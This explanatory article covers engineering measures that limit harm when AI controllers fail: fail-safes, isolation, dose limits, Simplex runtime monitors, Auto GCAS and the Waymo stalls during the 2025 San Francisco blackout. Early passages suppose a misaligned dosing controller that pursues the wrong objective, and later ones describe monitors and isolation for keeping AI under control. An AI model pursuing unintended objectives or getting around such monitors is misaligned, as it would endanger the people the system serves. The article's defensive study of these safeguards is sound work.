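# Limiting the physical and societal consequences of AI failures: fail-safes, isolation and resilient infrastructure

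## What does it mean to limit the consequences of an AI failure?

Limiting the consequences of AI failures is the part of AI safety concerned with reducing harm once an AI system has gone wrong. Other work in the field is meant to prevent failures, by giving the system better aims or making it handle harder inputs. The measures described here are designed on the assumption that some failures will happen anyway. They include valves that close when the power fails, limits on the machines and networks an AI system can reach, switches that cut a faulty system off from its neighbours, and reserves that last until someone fixes the fault. Engineers developed most of these measures before modern AI, for aircraft, reactors and chemical plants, where a rare failure can kill many people.

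Many water utilities, for example, add sodium hydroxide (lye) to drinking water to make it less acidic, which protects the pipes. Too much of it burns skin. Suppose a town lets an AI controller set the dose by reading the plant's sensors and adjusting the speed of a small chemical pump every few minutes, and one night the controller sets the dose far too high.

Overdoses like this happen without AI. In April 2007, a malfunction at the treatment plant in Spencer, Massachusetts, released too much lye into the town's water, and residents complained of burns after their morning showers, according to CBS News' *Lye In Water Blamed For Burns, Rashes*. Nearly 100 people needed treatment, mostly for minor injuries, and the state declared the water safe three days later, according to WBUR's *Spencer Water OK to Drink* (2007).

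### Three origins of failure

The controller might competently pursue the wrong aim. Say the vendor trained it to keep corrosion low, and corrosion falls as the water becomes less acidic. A controller that has learned only that less corrosion is better will keep adding lye even after the water is no longer fit to wash in. This is a failure of *alignment*, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend.

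Or its aim is fine and it makes a mistake. Heavy rain pushes the chemistry of the river outside anything in the training data, and the controller misjudges the dose. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, call this an out-of-distribution failure. The quality missing here is *technical robustness*, the ability to keep performing correctly on unusual, noisy or hostile inputs. (Their own definition of robustness is wider and takes in safe behaviour across a broad range of circumstances.)

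A failure can also start outside the AI, when something it depends on stops working. Suppose the controller runs in the vendor's data centre and the connection drops at night. The pump holds its last setting. If the town's demand for water then falls to a quarter, the same amount of lye enters a quarter as much water each minute, and the concentration quadruples. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) says evaluators should count failures of this delivery infrastructure among the risks of AI. Its example is the CrowdStrike crash of 2024, in which a security company's faulty update disabled computers around the world.

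Bad aims and dropped connections need different fixes, but the effect on the person in the shower is the same. From here on, *containment* means limiting how far the effects of a failure spread, whatever caused it. Writers on AI often use the word more narrowly, for confining a model so that it cannot get out of its test environment or act on the outside world. That narrower practice is *isolation*, which means restricting the networks, data, tools and machines that an AI system can reach. Isolation is one of several ways to contain a failure.

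A *fail-safe* is a design that moves a system to a less dangerous state when part of it fails. At the waterworks, it could be a chemical pump that stops by itself whenever the control signal disappears, which would have dealt with the dropped connection. Bloomfield and Rushby explain such designs with four system states. A system starts out OK, and a fault puts it into an error state. From there it returns to normal, drops into a safe or minimum-loss state, or goes on to a loss from which people must recover. Bloomfield and Rushby complain that the AI safety frameworks they examined offer little beyond adjusting the model, which they say "resembles the fox guarding the henhouse".

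The complaint's underlying point is that the danger of software depends on what it controls. An order for a hundredfold dose does no harm until a pump carries it out, so nobody can judge how safe the controller is without knowing about the pump, the pipes and the people they supply. The US aviation regulator already works this way. It certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, and assesses software only as part of a particular aircraft.

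### The chain from development to impact

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the path to harm as five steps, with an opportunity to intervene before each one. A developer builds an AI capability (development). The capability becomes available to various users (diffusion). Somebody uses it in a way that could cause harm, on purpose or by accident (use). A first harmful event follows (initial harm), which leads to further damage (impact). The paper adds that "operation" would be a more general word than "use", since an AI system that has slipped out of control may have no user.

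They then divide the interventions into two kinds. *Capability-modifying* interventions change which AI systems exist or who can get them, and so act before development or diffusion. *Adaptation* takes the systems and their spread as given and changes the world around them. Its three forms are avoidance, which makes the harmful use harder or more costly; defence, which reduces the chance or size of the initial harm once the use has occurred; and remedy, which reduces the damage afterwards. Climate policy has the same division, between cutting emissions and building flood defences. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a newsletter post by AI Resilience on the same framework, makes a comparison with road deaths. These began to fall around 1970, although the number of vehicles kept growing and cars had not become slower. The post credits seatbelts, crumple zones, speed limits and changed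 attitudes to drink-driving.

Applied to the waterworks, the chain looks like this:

| Step | At the waterworks | Intervention before the step | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | A vendor trains the dosing controller | Development | Alignment, technical robustness |
| Diffusion | Towns buy and install it | Diffusion | Release to one plant first |
| Use | The controller orders an overdose | Avoidance | Isolation |
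| Initial harm | Over-treated water enters the mains | Defence | Physical dose limit, fail-safe pump |
| Impact | Burns; a town without safe water | Remedy | Warnings, flushing, reserve supply |

The boundaries between the rows are not sharp. Bernardi and colleagues concede that what counts as the "initial harm" in an accident is partly a matter of choice. If the overdose order were the initial harm, the dose limit would become a remedy. They also count restricting an AI system's access to "actuators", the devices that carry out its commands, as avoidance, and a pump too small to overdose the water is arguably such a restriction. In their example of society losing control to AI decision-makers, they list research on making AI follow human wishes under defence, although it changes the AI. The chain is most useful for finding steps that nobody has prepared for.

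### One overdose, five measures

We can take the size of the overdose from a report in Oldsmar, Florida. In February 2021 the county sheriff announced that an intruder had raised the water treatment plant's lye setting from about 100 parts per million to 11,100, a 111-fold increase, and that an operator had noticed and reversed the change at once. The city manager said that alarms for pH, the measure of acidity, would otherwise have caught it. ASCE's *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (2021) quotes both men. WUSF's *Official says 'hack' of Oldsmar city water treatment plant in 2021 didn't happen* (2023) later reported that the FBI could not confirm any targeted intrusion, and that the same manager, who had since left the job, called the incident a "nonevent" that the operator may have caused by mistake.

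Now let the AI controller send that order.

Alignment would act before the controller issues an order. A controller that puts safe drinking water ahead of controlling corrosion has no reason to order 11,100 parts per million. This helps if the fault is in the controller's goal, but after the storm, a controller with the right goal can still miscalculate.

Technical robustness helps during the storm. A robust controller would still find roughly the right dose for the unusual river water, or would at least detect that its readings are unfamiliar and call an operator. Robustness does little to address a wrong objective. A more robust controller with the objective of minimizing corrosion would pursue that objective more reliably, whatever the weather.

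Isolation cannot stop the order from reaching the chemical pump, because the controller needs access to that one machine to do its job. Isolation can keep the controller away from everything else, such as the pH alarm settings and the plants of neighbouring towns, and keep outsiders away from the controller. Running the controller on a computer inside the plant would also remove the dependence on the vendor's connection, but the vendor could then no longer monitor or correct it remotely.

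A physical dose limit stops most of an overdose. If the pump can deliver at most three times the normal dose, an order for 111 times produces three. The limit works the same way whether the order came from a misaligned AI, a confused one, an intruder or a tired employee, so its protection doesn't depend on which account of the Oldsmar incident is right. *Cyber-Informed Engineering Workbook* (Wright and Lampe, 2024), a training exercise from Idaho National Laboratory in the United States, describes a fictional small water utility that wants this kind of protection as it moves its pumping stations to cloud control. Its ideal safeguard relies only on physics, has no network connection, and can be seen and checked by a worker without a computer. However, three times the normal dose, all night, may still hurt people, and a tighter limit leaves no room for days when the river water needs more lye.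 A maximum also does nothing to prevent an underdose, which is the greater worry for a disinfectant such as chlorine.

A reserve supply shortens the effects of an overdose without reducing the overdose itself. Once somebody notices the contamination, the utility can shut the affected main and supply the town from a separate tank, or from a neighbour's pipes, while crews flush the system. In Oxford, Massachusetts, in June 2021, a faulty valve let too much potassium hydroxide, a chemical similar to lye, into the water. The company learned of it from a customer with a rash who said the water felt "slippery". The pH had reached 11 at one point in the network, compared with a normal 7 to 7.5. The company then telephoned the affected households and flushed the lines, according to WaterWorld's *Mass. penalizes Aquarion Water Company for drinking water violation*. A reserve tank downstream of the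 same dosing pump would not have helped, because the contaminated water would have gone into it too.

### Why an average can mislead

To compare these measures, people need a way to measure risk. The usual shorthand is probability times consequence. For example, a 1-in-10 chance each year of an accident that hurts 20 people is a risk of 2 injuries a year on average. The total risk from several possible accidents is the sum of these products.

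Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, thought this shorthand misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. Some invented figures show the problem. The first row describes one town with a sticky valve, and the other rows describe an AI controller that doses the water of fifty towns at once.

| Case | Chance per year | People hurt | Average per year |
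|---|---|---|---|
| One town, sticky valve | 1 in 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Shared AI controller | 1 in 50,000 | 100,000 | 2 |
| Shared controller, better aligned | 1 in 500,000 | 100,000 | 0.2 |
| Shared controller, dose limits at every plant | 1 in 50,000 | 10,000 | 0.2 |

The valve and the shared controller do equal harm on average. But over ten years the valve has about a 65% chance of hurting someone, so the town will probably find out and repair it. The controller has a 1-in-5,000 chance of causing any accident in that time, so its record will almost certainly look spotless, even though an accident would injure 100,000 people.

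The last two rows matter more for the choice of measures. Better alignment makes the accident ten times rarer and dose limits make it ten times smaller, so the average is the same in both rows. But the worst case stays at 100,000 with better alignment and drops to 10,000 with dose limits. Whether that difference is worth paying for depends on how averse the town is to extreme outcomes. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, calls the expected value an insufficient definition of risk because a risk-averse decision-maker gives extra weight to the extremes.

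Kaplan and Garrick instead defined risk as the full set of triplets (*s*, *p*, *x*), where *s* is a scenario, *p* is its probability and *x* is the damage it would cause. One can use these triplets to draw a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. Prevention lowers the curve, and containment mostly shortens its high-damage end.

They also answered a critic who distrusted any such list because it might omit the worst accident. They added an entry, "other", for everything nobody had thought of, and estimated its probability like the rest. For AI systems that entry is probably large. The dose limit therefore has an advantage over a fix for any particular fault, because it also reduces the damage from unlisted causes, as long as they act through the pump.

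### Defence in depth

None of the five measures covers every case, so it makes sense to have several. Engineers call this *defence in depth*, the use of independent layers of safeguards so that if one fails, the others still work. Bengio and colleagues extend the idea to society as a whole, treating *societal resilience* as another layer on top of the safeguards that developers build. They define it as a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to the shocks that general-purpose AI may bring. (Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" more narrowly, for a society's capacity to adapt.) At the waterworks, the dose limit resists the shock, the reserve tank absorbs it, flushing the mains is recovery, and refitting the plant is adaptation. Bengio and colleagues also report that there is little concrete evidence on how well such measures work against AI-related harms. How much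 protection another layer adds depends heavily on whether it is independent of the others. If the AI controller and the pH alarm both rely on one probe, and it sticks at 7.2, the controller will keep adding lye to water that looks normal and the alarm will stay silent.

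## Can a machine stay safe when its AI controller gives a dangerous command?

A fixed cap on the dosing pump can protect a town because a hundredfold dose of lye is dangerous in any circumstances. For most machines, though, whether a command is safe depends on where the machine is and how fast it is moving. Full throttle is harmless on an empty road but deadly thirty metres from a wall, and a throttle cap low enough to prevent that crash would make the car useless on the road.

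In *runtime assurance*, a simpler, checked mechanism monitors the complex controller during operation, overrides its unsafe commands and lets the rest through unchanged. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial led by a US Air Force researcher, describes this as a way to separate safety from performance, because the complex controller carries out the mission while the mechanism enforces the safety limits. The complex controller can be a neural network, ordinary software or a human pilot. The mechanism gives the same guarantee for all of them, but only under demanding assumptions: working sensors, an accurate model of the machine, and a complete list of dangers.

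### The Simplex architecture

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha introduced. For a car, one cycle goes like this, and the cycle repeats several times a second:

1. The *primary controller*, say a neural network, proposes a command such as "accelerate".
2. The *monitor* predicts the position and speed the car would have after carrying out that command.
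3. The monitor checks whether the *backup controller*, a simple routine that brakes as hard as possible, could still stop the car from there.
4. The *switching rule* sends the network's command to the car if the check succeeds, and the backup's command if it fails.

Step 3 is the important one. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that machines have inertia. If the system made only the easier check, that the car will not have hit anything by the next cycle, it might by then be too late to act.

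Suppose the car starts in a state from which the brakes can stop it in time. The monitor lets a command through only if the brakes could still stop the car in time afterwards, and otherwise it applies the brakes. Either way, the car stays in a state from which it can stop in time, whatever the network proposes. This proof doesn't depend on how the network works, so engineers can retrain the network, or replace it with a much larger one, without redoing the proof. That matters in fields such as commercial aviation, where the most serious failures must be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. Hobbs and colleagues think that neural networks are often too complex for a rigorous proof about the network itself. They add that runtime assurance should raise confidence in a system and does not justify using a controller nobody trusts at all.

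In the traditional design, once the backup takes over, it keeps control for good, which usually ends the mission. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a second rule that returns control to the AI once the machine is comfortably far from the switching boundary. The threshold for returning control is stricter than the one for taking it, because otherwise the two controllers might alternate many times a second.

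The traditional design also needs a backup that has been proven safe in advance, and proving this is hard for complicated machines. Mehmood and colleagues removed this requirement. At every step, their backup proposes a complete escape plan that begins with the primary controller's command and ends in something the machine can do forever, such as standing still. The monitor simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, the monitor stores it and the machine carries out its first command. If not, the machine follows the last plan that passed. Even the backup can be an unproven neural network, because an unsafe plan never replaces a safe one. In one simulation, 15 F-16s had to cross a circle at the same time. Two collided when the neural networks flew unchecked, but with the stored plans all 15 stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

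### Why a car can break no limit and still be doomed

Engineers describe the monitor's check with two sets of states. The *constraint set* contains every state that currently breaks no limit. For a car driving at a wall, that is every combination of distance and speed in which the car hasn't hit the wall yet. The smaller *safe set* contains only the states from which the system can still be kept out of danger indefinitely. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car is in the constraint set because it hasn't hit the wall, but it is outside the safe set because no braking command can prevent the crash.

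The gap between the two sets exists because brakes, engines and control surfaces have limited strength. For the car we can calculate it. Call the speed *v*, the delay before the brakes act *t*, and the deceleration *a*. During the delay the car covers *vt*. Braking then takes *v*/*a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, which adds *v*²/2*a*. The car is in the safe set if its distance from the wall is at least

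*vt* + *v*²/2*a*.

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the stopping distance is 10 + 33, or about 43 metres. A car 40 metres from the wall at that speed will hit it, even though it has broken no limit. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car going twice as fast needs about 153 metres to stop.

On a slippery road the brakes might slow the car at only 3 m/s². The stopping distance from 20 m/s is then 10 + 67, or about 77 metres. If the monitor is still set to assume 6 m/s², it approves the network's commands until the wall is 43 metres away, then applies the brakes, and the car hits the wall at about 14 m/s (51 km/h). Every component has worked as designed, but the safety proof assumed stronger braking than the icy road allows.

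One solution is to assume a deceleration of 3 m/s² everywhere, but on a dry road the car would then brake 77 metres from the wall and stop with 33 metres to spare. It would brake this early at every obstacle, including many that the network was about to avoid. Hobbs and colleagues say real systems rarely, if ever, behave exactly as their models predict. One remedy they describe is to model a range of disturbances and require the machine to stay safe under all of them. A wider range gives more protection but restricts the primary controller more.

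### Changing a command as little as possible

Simplex gives the network full control until the last moment, then brakes the car as hard as possible. This is unpleasant for passengers, and rapid switching can wear out the machinery. Another family of methods, *active set invariance filters*, adjusts the network's command instead. Many times a second, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find, among the commands that keep the car in the safe set, the one closest to the network's.

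To see how this works, leave out the reaction delay and let *h* be the spare distance, meaning the distance to the wall minus the braking distance *v*²/2*a*. The filter finds the acceleration *u* that minimises

(*u* − *u*<sub>AI</sub>)², subject to: rate of change of *h* ≥ −γ*h*.

The condition limits how fast the car may use up its spare distance. With γ set to 1 per second, a car with 27 metres to spare may lose them at up to 27 metres per second, and a car with none to spare may lose none. For the car, the condition works out as *u* ≤ *a*(γ*h*/*v* − 1). At 20 m/s on a dry road this gives:

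| Distance to wall | Spare distance | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 27 m | +2 m/s² |
| 50 m | 17 m | −1 m/s² |
| 40 m | 7 m | −4 m/s² |
| 33 m | 0 m | −6 m/s² (full braking) |

If the network commands an acceleration of 1 m/s², the filter passes the command unchanged at 60 metres but replaces it with gentle braking at 50 metres. A Simplex monitor would not intervene until about 33 metres. The filter therefore intervenes sooner but more smoothly. Hobbs and colleagues simulated both methods on this kind of problem and also found the filters slightly more cautious.

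Both methods need a safe set, and finding one is usually the hard part. For a car facing a wall, the set depends on only two variables and can be written as a one-line formula. For machines with many variables, the calculation can become intractable, so engineers either use a smaller set that they can prove safe or have the monitor simulate the backup manoeuvre at every step.

### Pulling fighter jets out of dives

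The strongest evidence that runtime assurance works outside the laboratory comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), software for fighter jets in which a human pilot is the primary controller. Its monitor continuously predicts the jet's path and compares it with a stored map of terrain heights. When the predicted path touches the terrain, the autopilot takes over, rolls the jet upright and pulls up at about 5 g, five times the force of gravity, until the jet is no longer at risk of hitting the ground.

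In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in an F-16 while turning at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled it level and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In Thuloweit's Air Force article, *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the student recalls waking to the instructor's voice, seeing the ground coming and beginning to pull up. By then the system had already started the recovery.

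Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system, Auto GCAS, with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* gives 12 F-16s and three F-22s. The totals probably differ because they were published at different times. Counting a save requires judging what would have happened without the system, and the counts leave out crashes it failed to prevent. Still, an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has few other ways to survive. The laboratory says that flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these accidents. The US Navy will begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

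Hobbs and colleagues list preventing collisions with the ground last among the design requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. To do no harm, the system must stay inactive during aerial refuelling, or when a component it relies on has failed, since a jet with a faulty navigation system might otherwise roll upside down and pull into the ground. To avoid interfering, it must not activate during landings, and the pilot must be able to switch it off.

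The reasoning is that pilots will turn off a system that bothers them, leaving them unprotected. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up", an automatic climb with no collision coming, would probably be enough. In a 1995 study of what counts as a nuisance, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. If the automatic manoeuvre starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to avoid a crash, an alert pilot would already have acted, so it doesn't get in the way. Starting this late leaves little margin for errors in the map, the sensors or the predicted path. Pilots can reduce that margin further with a setting that shrinks the safety buffers for low-level flying.

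### Experiments with learned controllers

Experiments that replace the pilot with a neural network are much smaller. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built two machines, each with a single computer chip that hosts two strictly separated software environments. The first runs the neural network. The second runs the monitor and the backup, and only it can drive the motors. Because the two environments are separated, an attacker who takes over the network's side cannot switch off the monitor.

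Their first machine was a pendulum that a motor has to keep balanced upright. The monitor combines the pendulum's angles and speeds into a single number, which is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region where the researchers calculated that the backup can still recover it. The backup takes over at 1 and hands control back to the network at 0.1. When someone gave the pendulum a strong push, the network drove it towards instability, and the backup took over, steadied it and returned control.

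However, the monitor checked only the pendulum's current state, skipping the prediction in step 2 of the Simplex cycle. The researchers acknowledge that a full guarantee needs this prediction, but they left it out because computing time was short (the slowest control cycle they measured took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available) and the region they had calculated was much smaller than the true one. The omission never caused a failure in extensive tests, but those tests and the margin left by the smaller region give weaker assurance than a proof.

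The second machine was a wheeled rover that had to drive down a corridor. As it approached an obstacle, the backup limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped it until a person allowed it to continue. The team set these limits by testing, because the wheels slipped on the floor and made calculated braking distances unreliable. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, it began a safety stop within 100 milliseconds. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands, to as much as 2 m/s. The rover weaved, but the backup kept slowing it near the walls, and the rover reached the end of the corridor without a collision.

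One design choice slightly weakens that last result. Nesti and colleagues reduced the monitor's side margins because the corridor was only about two metres wide and cautious margins would have caused many needless stops. They justified this partly by noting that the network never commands more than 1 m/s, but the attack removed that limit. A monitor whose margins depend on the primary controller behaving normally no longer protects against every possible command, even if it handled this one.

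*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Sha, 2026) addresses the needless stops. It builds on an earlier design, Perception Simplex, in which a simple LiDAR detector (LiDAR measures distance with laser pulses) checks for obstacles that a driving network has missed and brakes if it finds one. That detector can't locate the lanes, so it may brake for a car parked harmlessly to one side. In the new design, the safety layer uses the network's estimate of the lane markings. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's lane, eases off the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane and ignores the rest.

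The team tested this in a driving simulator without traffic. To imitate a blind spot, they recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. Each design had ten runs in each situation:

| Design | Obstacle in lane: collisions | Obstacle in lane: routes finished | Obstacle beside lane: routes finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 0 | 1 |
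| Synergistic Simplex | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The car did not hit the obstacle beside the lane with any design. Both safety layers prevented every collision in the lane, but only by stopping the car in front of the obstacle, where the simulation ended. Bansal and colleagues therefore tried a second idea in another simulator, in which the safety layer sends the planning software the missed obstacle's location and lets it try to steer around the obstacle before the brakes come on. The car then finished 29 of 39 routes. The researchers have not yet tested the two ideas together in one vehicle.

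Runtime assurance can also affect what a network learns. Phan and colleagues trained controllers for a simulated pendulum in two ways. Some networks learned from the safe actions that the backup substituted for their dangerous ones. Others received a penalty for each dangerous action they proposed, although the pendulum never carried it out. In tests from 1,000 random starting positions, the networks that had learned from substitutions proposed a dangerous action in every run, and the penalised networks never did. The networks were tiny and the task was easy, but the result suggests that if a safety filter corrects an AI's mistakes during training, the AI may never learn to avoid them, and its safety will then depend entirely on the filter.

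### Where the guarantee runs out

A monitor can only work as well as it senses its surroundings. Bansal and colleagues prove that their LiDAR detector will find any obstacle that is tall enough for its distance, and they use this to set a maximum speed. By the braking formula, if the detector is reliable out to 50 metres, a car with a half-second delay can safely drive at about 78 km/h on a dry road, but only at about 57 km/h on the slippery one. Their proof assumes that no sensor fails and that obstacles are either stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a pedestrian stepping into the road.

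Using the network's lane markings gives the safety layer another dependency. If the network misses an obstacle and also misjudges the lane, the safety layer may place the obstacle in the next lane and only ease off the throttle. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge this and call the added risk marginal, but it can be large under their own formula. To take invented figures for a case where both faults are present, suppose the lane fault alone causes a failure 20% of the time, an unchecked obstacle fault causes one 90% of the time, and the lane fault leads the safety layer to misplace the obstacle half the time. The chance of failure is then 92% for the network alone, 20% with Perception Simplex and 56% with Synergistic Simplex. How much this matters depends on how often the two faults occur together. Both estimates come from the same sensors, so a single blinding sunset could cause both faults,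 much as a single stuck probe could give both the dosing controller and the pH alarm a false reading.

The constraint set contains only the dangers somebody thought to include. Auto GCAS compares the flight path with a terrain map, which does not show other aircraft, so its developers had to build a second system for mid-air collisions. The two systems can conflict, because a dive that avoids another jet may hit a hillside. Hobbs and colleagues describe two solutions. A combined system looks for a manoeuvre that satisfies every limit, but is much more expensive to develop. Separate systems are easier to check, but need a rule for conflicts, such as handling the most urgent danger first. That rule might keep an aircraft from hitting the ground by sending it into forbidden airspace.

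The machine also needs something safe to switch to. A car can brake to a halt, though a robotaxi that stops in the wrong place creates new dangers. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so its designers may have it fly in a circle until someone intervenes. A spacecraft's designers may choose an orbit that never brings it near its neighbour. All of these are temporary measures that work only while the fuel lasts or the road stays clear. A slow recovery can also be a problem. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, criticise existing methods for designing backups because they set no deadline for returning to normal operation, and propose a method that does.

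### Why software agents have no clear safe set

More and more AI systems are software agents, which send emails, edit files and buy things on a person's behalf. Suppose a company tells an agent to cut storage costs, and it proposes deleting a large folder. Could a monitor check this command the way it checks the car's commands?

The car's monitor needs the car's current state, which is a distance and a speed. For the folder, the state includes every program, employee and contract that depends on the files, and probably nobody at the company has a list of them. The monitor also has to predict what the command will do. School physics is enough for the car, but for the agent somebody would have to model how colleagues, customers and other software will react. Lastly, the monitor needs a backup action that is safe indefinitely. The agent may not have one, because stopping halfway through the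 deletion could leave the remaining files useless, and it can't take back an email it has sent.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, want to put a Simplex layer beneath robots and vehicles that use large general-purpose AI models. To do this, the system must translate its sensor data into an explicit list of objects and their relations that monitors and proofs can use. They warn that errors in perception carry over into this list, and that in open-ended surroundings the list often matches the world only partially. They also say that open-ended neural components are severely difficult to verify by formal proof, partly because someone first has to specify what correct behaviour is.

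Some parts of an agent's work have a clear safe set. For example, an agent might have a budget of $500 and a payment system that refuses anything above the remaining balance. The state is one number, simple subtraction predicts how each payment will change it, and the backup action, paying nothing, is always available. Engineers can also create a backup where none existed, such as by moving deleted files to a folder that keeps them for 30 days, so that people can restore them if they notice the mistake in time. But the budget check limits only spending, so an agent that stays within its $500 can still buy the wrong thing or send a customer's records to the seller.

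## When does stopping make things worse?

For a car, the backup in runtime assurance is to brake to a halt, and the safety proof counts the car as safe for as long as it stays stopped. But a car stopped on a city street may block an ambulance. The proof covers only the car and whatever it might hit, so it leaves out the harm that the delay could do to the patient.

Fail-safe design suits machines that are harmless when stopped. The waterworks' lye pump is one, because the water becomes more corrosive without it, but the pipes can tolerate that for a day. If the chlorine pump stops, however, people may drink live bacteria, so it needs *fail-operational* design, which keeps essential functions running after a failure. The usual method is duplication, such as a second pump with its own power supply that starts when the first one fails. This costs more than a fail-safe, and someone has to test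 the standby regularly or it may fail when it is needed. The standby doesn't have to provide full service; delivering one fixed dose of chlorine may be enough overnight.

A car that develops a fault can abandon its trip, but it has to keep driving until it reaches a safe place to stop. From the middle lane of a motorway at 72 km/h, it might need twenty seconds to reach the hard shoulder, and in that time it can travel up to 400 metres. Stopping in the lane would take only brakes, but to reach the shoulder the car needs its steering, brakes, sensors and computer to keep working the whole way.

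### The minimal risk condition

An automated vehicle that cannot continue its trip should reach a stable, stopped state called its *minimal risk condition*. The term comes from SAE J3016, the engineering standard that sorts driving automation into levels. At level 3, a person in the car must be ready to take over when prompted. China's new mandatory standard, which takes effect in July 2027, will require level 3 cars to monitor whether the driver is ready, according to People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). At level 4, nobody has to be ready, so the system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Companies class their driverless robotaxis as level 4.

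The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, says he has been pushing for four years to add a minimum safety requirement to this concept. The standard requires a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, but sets no limit on the risk that remains. A company could therefore claim that a car stopped in the middle of a junction has done what level 4 requires.

Smith bases a car's automation level on what it does while waiting for help from a remote employee. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, it is properly level 4. If it pauses in a live traffic lane in a way that a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 arguably fits better. His reasoning seems to be that the car still depends on a person to get it out of trouble, even though that person is in an office.

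A minimum standard would be hard to write. When the steering fails in a tunnel, stopping in the lane may be the best any driver could do, and the car would have no way to comply with a strict rule against it. Smith's comparison with a human driver offers a way around this, because the rule could require the car to do what a competent driver would do with the parts that still work. A fully working car that sits at a junction because the traffic lights are out would usually fail that test.

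### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the area. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator in a filing that 829 of its robotaxis were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. In some cases, the car sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it may cross, and stands still until somebody answers. The assistant advises the car on the safest action but doesn't drive it (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). By Waymo's count, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day (*Autonomously navigating the real world*, 2025). But the requests came in faster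 than the assistants could answer them.

The city gave its side in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the police, fire and emergency departments. Together the two filings give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From noon | Signals begin to go dark; Waymo sees no notable problems |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew to reach the substation finds a Waymo car blocking traffic |
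| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above normal and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:32 p.m. | Fire crews set out for another fire; a Waymo car blocks one of them, and at 5:53 a dispatcher is still on hold |
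| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars |

Cars that were already stuck remained in the streets after Waymo suspended the service. A Waymo manager later told city supervisors that the company had not paused service earlier because it wanted riders to reach their destinations, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

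City dispatchers called Waymo's telephone hotline for emergency services 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. They spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, most of it on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. In the end the mayor contacted the company directly. SFMTA adds that something similar had happened six months earlier, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

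### How many stoppages were there?

At a hearing in January, Waymo cited trade secrets and declined to say how many of its robotaxis had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Three weeks later it disclosed the number, 1,593. California counts a "stoppage event" when a car stands still for at least 120 seconds and cannot proceed without outside help.

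The figure of more than 1,500 counts stops, not cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, both mistakenly reported it as the number of stalled robotaxis. Only 829 were in the area, so the average was nearly two stops per car. Some stops had nothing to do with dark signals, since Waymo says the total includes those caused by congestion and other people's driving. The total also excludes waits shorter than two minutes.

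In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the other roughly 60, someone had to retrieve it. Waymo told KQED that its own crews and tow trucks made 62 retrievals and first responders made two, but the city's records show first responders moving cars in at least four incidents.

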